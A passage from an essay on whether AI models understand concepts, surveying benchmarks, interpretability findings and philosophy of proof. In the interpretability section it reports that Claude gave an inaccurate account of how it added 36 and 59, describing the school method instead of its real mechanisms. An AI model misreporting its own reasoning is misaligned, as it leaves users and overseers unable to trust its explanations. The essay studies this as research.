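The averages also hide large differences. In game theory, Google's Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model Qwen2-VL failed every writing task. Some of those tasks required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, which a person who understood Pareto optimality could easily get wrong. Experts accepted every example of a bias that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 wrote or edited, but Claude disagreed with the experts about 31% of the time on whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. Such posts are often ambiguous, and the "correct" label was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

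A bigger weakness is the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) gives some support to the idea that human errors are regular. It describes people's wrong answers on abstract grid puzzles as highly structured, with many people sharing the same ones. But one regular human error is that students memorise definitions they cannot apply. If that is common, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and the models' failures are more like human ones than the word "potemkin" suggests.

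The group partly anticipated this. It ran a further analysis that counted a keystone as passed only if the model had also judged several examples correctly, then checked whether the model got the next ten right. Success rose only modestly. This makes it less likely that the problem comes from using definitions alone, although people might also have failed to get ten in a row.

The tests of self-agreement need no outside labels. In the first, nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept, 2,880 in all. The researchers later showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one fitted the concept. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in under 2% of cases and GPT-4o in 32%. A slightly wrong but stable idea of the concept would not explain a model disagreeing with itself this often.

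The second test began with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them, and produced versions of its answers with a subtle error. It then graded the answers in separate conversations. If the model marks its own supposedly correct answer wrong, either the answer or the grade is mistaken. The group calls the resulting rate a lower bound because the procedure misses any case in which the model approves its own mistaken answer.

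But the procedure also counts ordinary carelessness as misunderstanding. People overlook subtle errors too, even in subjects they know well. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about examples but gave an unexpected grade 33% of the time, so the two tests probably measure different things.

The models got 94% of definitions right but only 60% of new examples, and that gap is still hard to dismiss. For these models, a good explanation of a concept was poor evidence that they could use it. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with current ones, which may do much better.

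### Correct answers from unintended rules

Mancoridis and colleagues studied correct explanations followed by wrong answers. Melanie Mitchell, who wants systems to be right for the right reason, is more concerned about correct answers that rest on a poor explanation. Her group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for such answers on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

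Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. Models usually receive the grids as tables of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. The group asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the new grid and the rule. Team members then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit them.

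In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them by size, and return the second smallest. This rule makes no sense for colours, because no colour is "smaller" than another, but it happened to give the right answer.

When the models received the grids as digits, o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

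The comparison with people is rough. The people saw pictures, and might also have used odd numerical rules if they had seen tables of digits. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. The models' rules are also in some doubt, since a model could find the answer one way and report another, though the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

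Beger and colleagues stress that an unintended rule is not a mistake. A few demonstrations always fit more than one rule, and nothing in the puzzle excludes Claude's. If someone assigned different digits to the colours, the intended rule would still work, but Claude's could fail. The ability view would separate the two rules by choosing a variation on which they give different answers. The group's preliminary experiments on the original ARC puzzles, which inspired ConceptARC, suggest that models do depend too much on the standard numbering.

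A single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of the cases they could compare. A model sometimes found the concept in one run and a shortcut in another on the same puzzle.

When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they instead stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40% against 29% for o3, and 24% against 6% for Gemini). Beger and colleagues treat the correct rules as a sign of competence and conclude that accuracy underestimates it in this setting. But a correct rule followed by a wrong application is almost exactly what Mancoridis and colleagues call a potemkin, and they treat the wrong application as a sign that the correct statement did not reflect understanding.

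A tester can check whether a failure reflects poor execution or poor understanding by making execution easier and seeing whether the failure disappears. For the grids, it largely does. The models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture, and o3 was far more accurate when it received digits instead. For rhymes, a tester could provide a phonetic spelling of each word, since a model that works with written tokens may know what a rhyme is but misjudge how a word sounds. If the failures persisted, there would be a stronger case that the model's understanding is hollow.

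### Orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

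They trained a fairly small network, of the same general type as a language model, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict positions extremely accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should have needed few examples to learn this.

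The network's force predictions were poor. The team took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit them. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none was sensible. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to predictions from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause the failure.

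In this experiment, the researchers gave the network two true force values from each test orbit. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so the network only had to account for distance. This addresses the objection that the network could not have known a light planet's mass because that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. A version with two bodies of similar mass also produced a wrong formula.

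The same paper offers a general test, called an inductive bias probe, of how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new data. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If a network represents the game by its positions, then after a little training on any new task that depends only on the position, it should treat those sequences alike and usually treat different positions differently. In the paper's notation, φ(x) is the true state behind an input x, and m_D is the function the network learns from a small dataset D. The probe measures how often m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′), and how often the outputs differ when the states differ, averaged over many datasets.

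The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello almost always chose legal moves but did badly on this probe. When trained to reconstruct the board, they often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had apparently kept as much of the position as predicting moves requires. Learning to predict moves still helped with judging which colour had more pieces. A network that had first learned to predict moves reached about 96% accuracy on that question, against 75% for one trained from scratch.

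The orbit study has a less informative appendix on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five orbits, with ten known force values per orbit, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, but the researchers had not told the models that the numbers were forces, which a physics graduate might also miss. Still, recognising where a law applies without a hint is part of understanding it.

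A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the network failed to find Newton's law because of its design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was poor, so it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long memory, their network fitted an ellipse through all the past positions, as Kepler did. When they limited its memory to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

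So this type of network can learn either kind of solution, and predicting orbits does not by itself favour Newton's. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask something that the ellipse cannot answer, such as how the planet would move if its sun suddenly lost half its mass.

### Puzzles that grow without changing

Another way to test for a general method is to make a problem longer without changing how it is solved. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple that Kambhampati cites as evidence of an inference horizon, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, among other puzzles. The solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but the method is the same for every n. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 did well on small stacks,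 but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero on larger ones. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) puts the collapse at around eight disks.

The models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle were weaker evidence against understanding than they seemed. The eight-disk version takes 255 moves, so a solver that knew the method perfectly but had a 1% chance of error on each move would finish without a mistake only about 8% of the time. The models also did no better when given the algorithm, which suggests that at least part of the problem was carrying it out. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would have tested knowledge of the method more directly.

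The result is now mainly of historical interest. Bubeck may well be right that newer models don't have the problem, but he works for their developer, and the Quanta Magazine article includes no figures to support his claim. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory obtained results like Apple's, told the magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

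### How much a finite test can establish

The main objection to the ability view is that a system can pass any finite test using the wrong method. Claude found the middle colour by sorting digits, and the orbit network predicted planets' orbits without using Newton's law. Whatever questions the tester adds, some other wrong method will give the right answers to those too.

Defenders reply that we judge people's understanding in the same way. After an hour's oral examination, a professor may decide that a student understands game theory without examining the student's brain. Defenders argue that if finite evidence is enough for the student, it would be unfair to demand more from a machine.

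The reply is right that finite evidence can be enough, but it doesn't follow that the same evidence is enough for both a student and a model. The professor knows that students have limited memories, and that those who can explain an equilibrium and find one in a new game can usually do the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people who understand the subject pass her exam, as do 5% of those who don't. A pass then multiplies the odds of understanding by 19. A model has learned from far more text than any student could read, including many past exams. If the 95% figure also held for models, but 60% of models without understanding could pass, a pass would multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

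This is the lasting point of the work on keystones, and it holds despite the doubts about the potemkin rates. Testers have to measure which abilities go together in a model, and the answer may change with a new generation of models. If future models that define a concept correctly almost always apply it correctly, definitions will become good evidence of understanding in them as well.

Testers can also make it harder for a system to succeed without understanding. Twenty independent yes/no changes to a problem give more than a million versions, too many to have appeared in any textbook. If a system solves 300 versions drawn at random without a mistake, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 1% of the whole set, even if she doesn't know how the system works. This result applies only to the set from which she drew. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same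 point about exams. A score of 95% on one sample of questions predicts about 95% on another sample of the same kind, but it can't be used to predict performance on different tasks.

So the number of questions matters less than the range they come from. Someone who wants to rely on a system for new mathematics needs to know how it handles problems unlike those in the test, but she can't randomly sample problems that nobody has thought of yet. The best she can do is choose variations that would expose the wrong routes she can imagine, and models also find routes that people would not imagine, such as Claude's rule about sorting digits.

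If a system succeeded across the whole range, including every variation anyone could devise, Dennett would say that it understood, and that calling how it reached its answers "wrong" no longer meant anything. His opponents disagree, and some point to Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast stored list. No one could build such a machine, because the list would be impossibly long. Any real system that did as well would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, which gives the ability theorist a reason to treat good performance over a wide enough range as a sign of real structure inside.

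## The view that understanding must be looked for inside the system

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know how a system reaches its answers, however well it does on tests. The philosophical case for looking inside draws heavily on Ned Block's imaginary machine with a stored list of replies, described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block was arguing against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He imagined all the conversations that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. A large team picks out those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores them in the machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and prints its second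 sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine would pass every one-hour test, and it could also have replied sensibly to any question the judge didn't ask. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team had done all the thinking. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that the person copying them is a brilliant player.

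Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them all up, is not intelligent. He did not require the processing to be like ours, and would still call friendly Martians intelligent if they turned out to think by quite different means. He admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing that the lookup machine lacked.

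### A table too big for the universe

Block estimated that an hour's conversation would need around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not think this mattered, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepted the logical point but thought it had almost no bearing on real tests. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argued that passing a test can rule out mere memorising, provided the machine obeys some very weak physical limits. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculated how long a conversation a table of memorised replies could sustain. Spoken English carries roughly 5 bits of information per word. At 200 words a minute that is about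 16.7 bits per second, so a judge who talks for t seconds could say about 2^(16.7t) different things, and the table needs an entry for each.

A table that filled a ball 13.8 billion light years across, with one bit in every cube whose sides are a Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), would hold about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. Shieber calls this a gross overestimate. Even so, the table would run out after 610 ÷ 16.7, or about 37 seconds. In a universe ten times older, it would last less than a second longer. Most of the table would also be too far away to consult, because no signal travels faster than light, and allowing for this cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A table filling a ball one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last under six seconds.

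Any real system that passes an hour's test is therefore doing something other than looking up whole conversations. But Shieber's calculation does not exclude a more practical machine that Block had already suggested. Ordinary people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a fairly small store of conversations and some tricks, like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence with "father" in it, the program could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.

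The physical objection also concedes Block's main claim, as Block pointed out, because requiring a real machine to manage without an impossibly large table puts a condition on how the machine works. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) builds this condition into a formula. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂m ÷ (mb), which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. Calculating the score requires knowing how the system stores its answers, as well as which answers it gives.

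Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubted that Block's lookup table was obviously stupid. He supposed that cognitive science might one day produce a program that models a human mind. Software could then transform that program automatically, working out its replies in advance until only a table was left. McDermott argued that anyone who credits the original program with a mind should credit the table with one too. Block could answer that the thinking took place while the software was filling the table. Either way, the dispute is about where the replies came from, which can't be settled from the replies themselves.

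A language model is not a table of whole conversations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates why the difference matters with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't be used to look up 13 × 12. But a model that goes beyond its stored cases might still be Block's hybrid on a huge scale, with a great many memorised passages and tricks. Researchers have to examine models to find out whether this is so.

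### Three tiers

A researcher looking for understanding inside a model needs to know what would count as understanding. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

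| Tier | What the model connects | What researchers would have to find |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to the thing in all its forms, responds strongly to nothing else, and affects the output |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Concepts, so as to represent facts | Stored links between features, or an internal record that the model updates and uses |
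| Principled understanding | Many facts, through one rule | A circuit that computes the answer in every case, including cases absent from training |

A "feature" here is something the network has learned to distinguish. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most researchers think that features are directions in this space. The further the point lies in the direction for "bridge", the more strongly the network represents a bridge. A network can represent more features than it has units because the directions overlap slightly, so a single unit may contribute to hundreds of features. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a long list of possible features while using only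 a few at a time.

Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages, and to pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, although other landmarks might activate it weakly. A feature could match the bridge this way without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers also fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude usually answers that it has none, but now it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is the most important evidence because it shows that the feature affects the model's output.

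Beckmann and Queloz's main example for the second tier is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of Othello moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Li's team withheld from training every game that began with one particular move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still produced legal moves in them. This is hard without keeping track of the board, since each move can flip several discs.

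To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team trained probes, which are small programs that try to detect a fact from the network's activations. The simplest kind calculates w · x + b, where x is the list of activations and w and b are numbers fixed during the probe's own training, and reports the fact as present if the result is positive. Simple probes for "black" and "white" did badly. More complicated ones got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, but they might have been computing the board themselves rather than reading it from the activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues then replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", and simple probes became almost perfect. The network had recorded the board from the perspective of the player about to move. When researchers altered the network's record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

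The poor performance of Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks on new tasks need not contradict this. A network could keep a record of the board and use it to choose legal moves, but make little use of it in other tasks. Nanda's team found that Othello-GPT relied on the record less towards the end of a game, when few empty squares remain and simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

### A network that turned numbers into rotations

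The clearest example of the third tier is another small network that Nanda's team described in 2023. It learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, where 0 follows 112. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers gave the network examples of such sums with their answers, but no rule.

A table would be enough for this task, since there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. By examining the trained network's settings and interfering with parts of it, however, the researchers found that it was calculating. Beckmann and Queloz explain the method, which for 55 + 71 goes as follows:

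1. Place each number on a circle. The number a becomes a rotation through a/113 of a full turn, so 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. The network represents each rotation by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the rotations with the formulas taught in school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. These give 0.750 and 0.662, which belong to a rotation of 41.4°.
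3. Compare this with the rotation for every possible answer c. The score is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 when the two rotations match. The rotation for 13 is 41.4°, so 13 gets the top score.

The network never has to subtract 113. The two rotations add up to 401.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4°.

The scores in step 3 are too close together for comfort. A cosine curve is almost flat at its peak, so the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. The network gets round this by doing the same calculation on five circles at once, with the numbers going round each circle at a different speed. Two circles are enough to see why this helps. Suppose that on the second one the numbers go round 20 times as fast (a speed chosen here for illustration):

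| Candidate answer | Score on the slow circle | Score on the fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The number 13 is hard to distinguish from 14 on the slow circle and from 30 on the fast one, so only the right answer scores highly on both.

Before it learned this method, the network memorised its examples. It soon answered all of them correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". In these experiments it happened only when the training penalised large weights, which discouraged the network from storing thousands of separate answers.

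To see what happened before the jump, the team disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. Disabling the rotation circuit left only the memorised answers, and disabling everything else left only the circuit. The circuit had been forming while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as the penalty removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit's answers.

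The network's new way of representing the problem took shape gradually and before its success, although from outside the long failure followed by sudden success resembles an "Aha!" The process also took thousands of rounds of training, whereas a person has an insight while working on a problem. Dating the change in a network's representation from the moment its answers improve would therefore be a mistake.

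Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the experiment against the claim that language models only memorise and apply shallow rules of thumb. The experiment does show that training on examples can produce a general method. Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unites thousands of facts under one principle and covers new cases.

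That seems too generous. A pocket calculator also has a circuit that covers every case, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Unlike a calculator, the network found its own method, but it can do very little else with it. It can't follow an explanation or give one, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could handle a loop of 59 numbers without more training. It would fail almost every item on Hills's list of abilities. Understanding may require a general circuit, but people who hold the ability view have good reason to want more.

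### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Large language models can talk about their methods as well as use them. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a way of tracing which features in a model lead to a particular answer. One of their examples was Claude 3.5 adding 36 and 59.

Beckmann and Queloz describe several mechanisms that worked on the sum in parallel. One estimated it at about 92. Another found only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. These two results already favour 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. A further mechanism indicated that the last two digits were 95, and combining the results gave the correct answer.

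When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens. That method correctly explains why the answer is 95, but it was not an accurate account of how Claude had found it. The last-digit mechanism is a little like the first step of the school method, and Beckmann and Queloz see some likeness to carrying. But Claude also made a rough estimate of the total at the same time, which is not part of the school method.

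The way Claude learned explains the mismatch. It could predict sums with any method that gave the right number, but to predict how people explain their sums, it had to learn the school method, which appears in many textbooks. Nothing required its explanations to match how it added, so it could describe its own work falsely without intending to mislead anyone.

This is among the most useful results in the field on the question of insight, because researchers could compare a model's explanation with its mechanism. The two differed even though the answer was right and the explanation was mathematically sound. A reader with only the text would have had no reason to suspect the difference.

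The example is limited, though, because Claude gave its explanation after it had the answer, like the expert who sees a result at once and writes out reasons later. A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so in a long calculation it may write down a carried digit and then use it. Testing whether it does requires changing or deleting parts of the trace.

### Principles among shortcuts

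Researchers have typically found parallel mechanisms like those in the addition example. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 used at least two pathways. The words "plays" and "sport" activated one that favoured sports in general, including football, while the name activated another that strongly favoured basketball. Othello-GPT combined its record of the board with local rules for particular squares, and with units that tracked how far the game had gone and favoured moves that are common late in the game.

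Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some of them unify facts in the way understanding requires, and others are memorised passages or shortcuts. They compare the model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone. This is fairly close to Block's hybrid, with the important difference that some of the members understand what they are doing.

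A model can contain a sound mechanism and not reliably act on it. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can override it. One example is the argument "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, therefore some apples are institutions." The conclusion follows from the premises (given that there are apples), but models were less likely to accept this argument than one with sensible premises about fruit. In this case, there is no simple answer to whether the model understands logic.

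There is some evidence that the memorised part can be separated from the rest. Merullo and colleagues measured how much a small change to each part of a model increases its errors, on average over many texts. Parts that matter for many different texts score high on this measure, and parts that matter for only a few score low. When the team removed the low-scoring parts, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

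People also take shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases. They see little sign of such control in models. They infer that even broad success gives less reason to trust a model than it would give to trust a person, since the next problem may trigger a different mixture of mechanisms. The inference is sound, but how much less trust is appropriate depends on how often shortcuts determine the model's answers, which testers can measure without examining its internals.

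The argument is also dated in one respect. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which training has fixed in a circuit, from "fluid" understanding, in which a model discovers a new principle while working on a problem. A new proof seems to need the fluid kind. They thought models were weak at it and pointed to the ARC puzzles as the main test. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original set. The score does not show whether models now find new rules as they work or have acquired a much better stock of old ones.

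### How far anyone can see inside

The modular addition network is so small, and its task so narrow, that researchers could work out almost everything it did. They understand only parts of how large models work. Anthropic's tracing method extracts the circuit for a single prompt, and the circuit for 36 + 59 does not show how the model handles calculus. Researchers have traced how Claude plans a poem, reaches a medical diagnosis and decides when to break a line of text, but the text in each case is short compared with a reasoning trace that runs for many pages. Models of Claude 3.5's generation date from 2024, and newer models may work differently.

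Researchers also disagree about what they are finding. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the pattern represents. A sparse autoencoder may also find a single feature with one setting and several narrower ones with another, and researchers have no agreed way to decide which division is right. Williams and colleagues suspect there may be no single correct division, just as biologists can describe an animal by its organs or its cells. In that case, researchers should judge a description by whether it helps them predict and change what the model does.

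Beckmann and Queloz cite a more worrying result, that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look meaningful even from an untrained network with random weights. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real. Interventions provide stronger evidence, though fixing a feature at ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

All these methods require access to the network's settings or activations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the settings of their leading models, so outsiders can study those models this way only as far as the companies permit. For example, any mathematician can check the proof by which an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, but only OpenAI can look for the computations that produced it.

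Even with full access to a model's internals, researchers would have difficulty knowing what to look for. Nanda's team recognised the rotation method because they already knew the trigonometry. If a model found a proof through a new idea, researchers might not recognise the idea in its activations. They also have no agreed way to tell an insightful computation from any other.

If insight is a change in how a solver represents a problem, researchers could test for it inside the model. Suppose a model's reasoning trace shows it dropping grids of points and turning to number fields. Researchers could check whether features connected with number fields became active before the words appeared, and whether suppressing those features made the model miss the new approach while leaving its other mathematics intact. If both held, they would have evidence that a change in representation led to the new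 approach. They still wouldn't know whether the model understood why number fields help or had only learned that mathematicians often try them at that stage, because a feature that responds to number fields would be active in both cases.

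## The view that a checked result needs no insight behind it

A mathematician who wants to rely on a model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture can check the proof without examining the model's activations. If the proof is valid, the conjecture is false, whatever went on inside the model. Some scientists and engineers think the same applies to discoveries in general. They don't deny that insight exists, but they think a result should be judged by the evidence for it, which doesn't include the discoverer's state of mind.

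### Where an idea comes from and whether it is right

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this view its standard vocabulary in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He distinguished the context of discovery, how someone came to think of an idea, from the context of justification, the reasons for accepting it. Someone may get an idea from luck, a dream or a mistake. Psychologists can study how that happens, but in Reichenbach's view it doesn't affect whether the idea is right.

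The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas, mostly without proofs, and said that a goddess had shown him some of them in dreams. Other mathematicians later proved most of the formulas, and where he got them doesn't affect how those proofs are judged. But even with his exceptional insight, his work needed checking, because some of his claims about prime numbers were false. His colleague G. H. Hardy explained that Ramanujan had in effect ignored the complex zeros of the zeta function, which control how the primes are distributed.

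Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), leads to a similar conclusion. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works. For example, most people recognise faces reliably but can't say how.

On this view, an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable process. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, and that a checker accepts every valid proof and one in a billion invalid ones. In a billion attempts, the checker would accept about a million valid proofs and one invalid one, so only about one accepted proof in a million would be wrong.

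Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he seems to have no better reason for this belief than for any other hunch. This objection does little to weaken the argument for checked proofs, because people know how proof checkers work and have good reasons to trust them.

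A more relevant difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that the process behind a belief can be described in many ways, and its reliability depends on the description. The process behind a proof could be described as "Claude" or as "Claude plus a proof checker", and only the combination has the reliability in the example. An accepted proof is therefore weak evidence about what Claude writes without a checker.

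### A proof too long to read

Philosophers debated unreadable proofs long before language models existed. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which this map would have to contain. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in it, so no map needs five colours.

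Thomas Tymoczko accepted the theorem, but argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that accepting it changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could survey a proof, which meant going through all of it and seeing that it worked. Nobody could do this for Appel and Haken's calculation. Tymoczko concluded that people believed the theorem partly on empirical grounds, as they believe the result of an experiment.

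Tymoczko imagined a society of Martian mathematicians whose greatest member, Simon, first proves his results in the usual way and later justifies them with the words "Simon says". His results always hold up, so the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko asked how an appeal to a computer was any different.

Simon gives only a verdict, whereas a formal proof sets out every step, and anyone who distrusts one checker can write another. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 using Coq, a program similar to Lean. Trusting that proof is more like trusting an experiment that many laboratories have repeated than like trusting Simon. In 1980, Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that surveying is a way of finding out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Tymoczko was still right that knowledge from a computer proof depends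 partly on facts about machines, but knowledge from a long human proof also depends on memory, printed journals and the word of colleagues.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians trust theorems because colleagues read, use and rework the proofs. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes their remark that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". His own case studies suggest that including one is now often practical for authors.

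### AlphaFold and Bubeck's test

Scientists rely heavily on AlphaFold, although nobody can explain its workings. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 competition, the organisers compared AlphaFold's predictions with shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. Many predictions were accurate to about the width of an atom. Biologists can now look up predictions for more than 200 million proteins, with scores that estimate how reliable each part is. They use AlphaFold much like a measuring instrument with a good record. Unlike a valid proof, however, a prediction remains a well-supported guess until someone tests it by experiment.

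Sébastien Bubeck would also judge models by their results. In 2023, he and his colleagues at Microsoft suggested in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that the only real test of understanding might be whether a system can produce new knowledge, such as new theorems, which language models could not yet do. He deserves some credit for naming the test before any model had passed it. But he offered it as a test of understanding, so he disagrees with people who think understanding doesn't matter. If somebody showed that a model had found a proof by blind search, the theorem would still be true, but Bubeck could no longer use it as evidence that the model understood.

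### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note on his website that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives the figures for numbers up to a million, where there are 78,498 primes and the estimate is about 78,627. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected such errors with the zeta function. For s greater than 1 this is the sum

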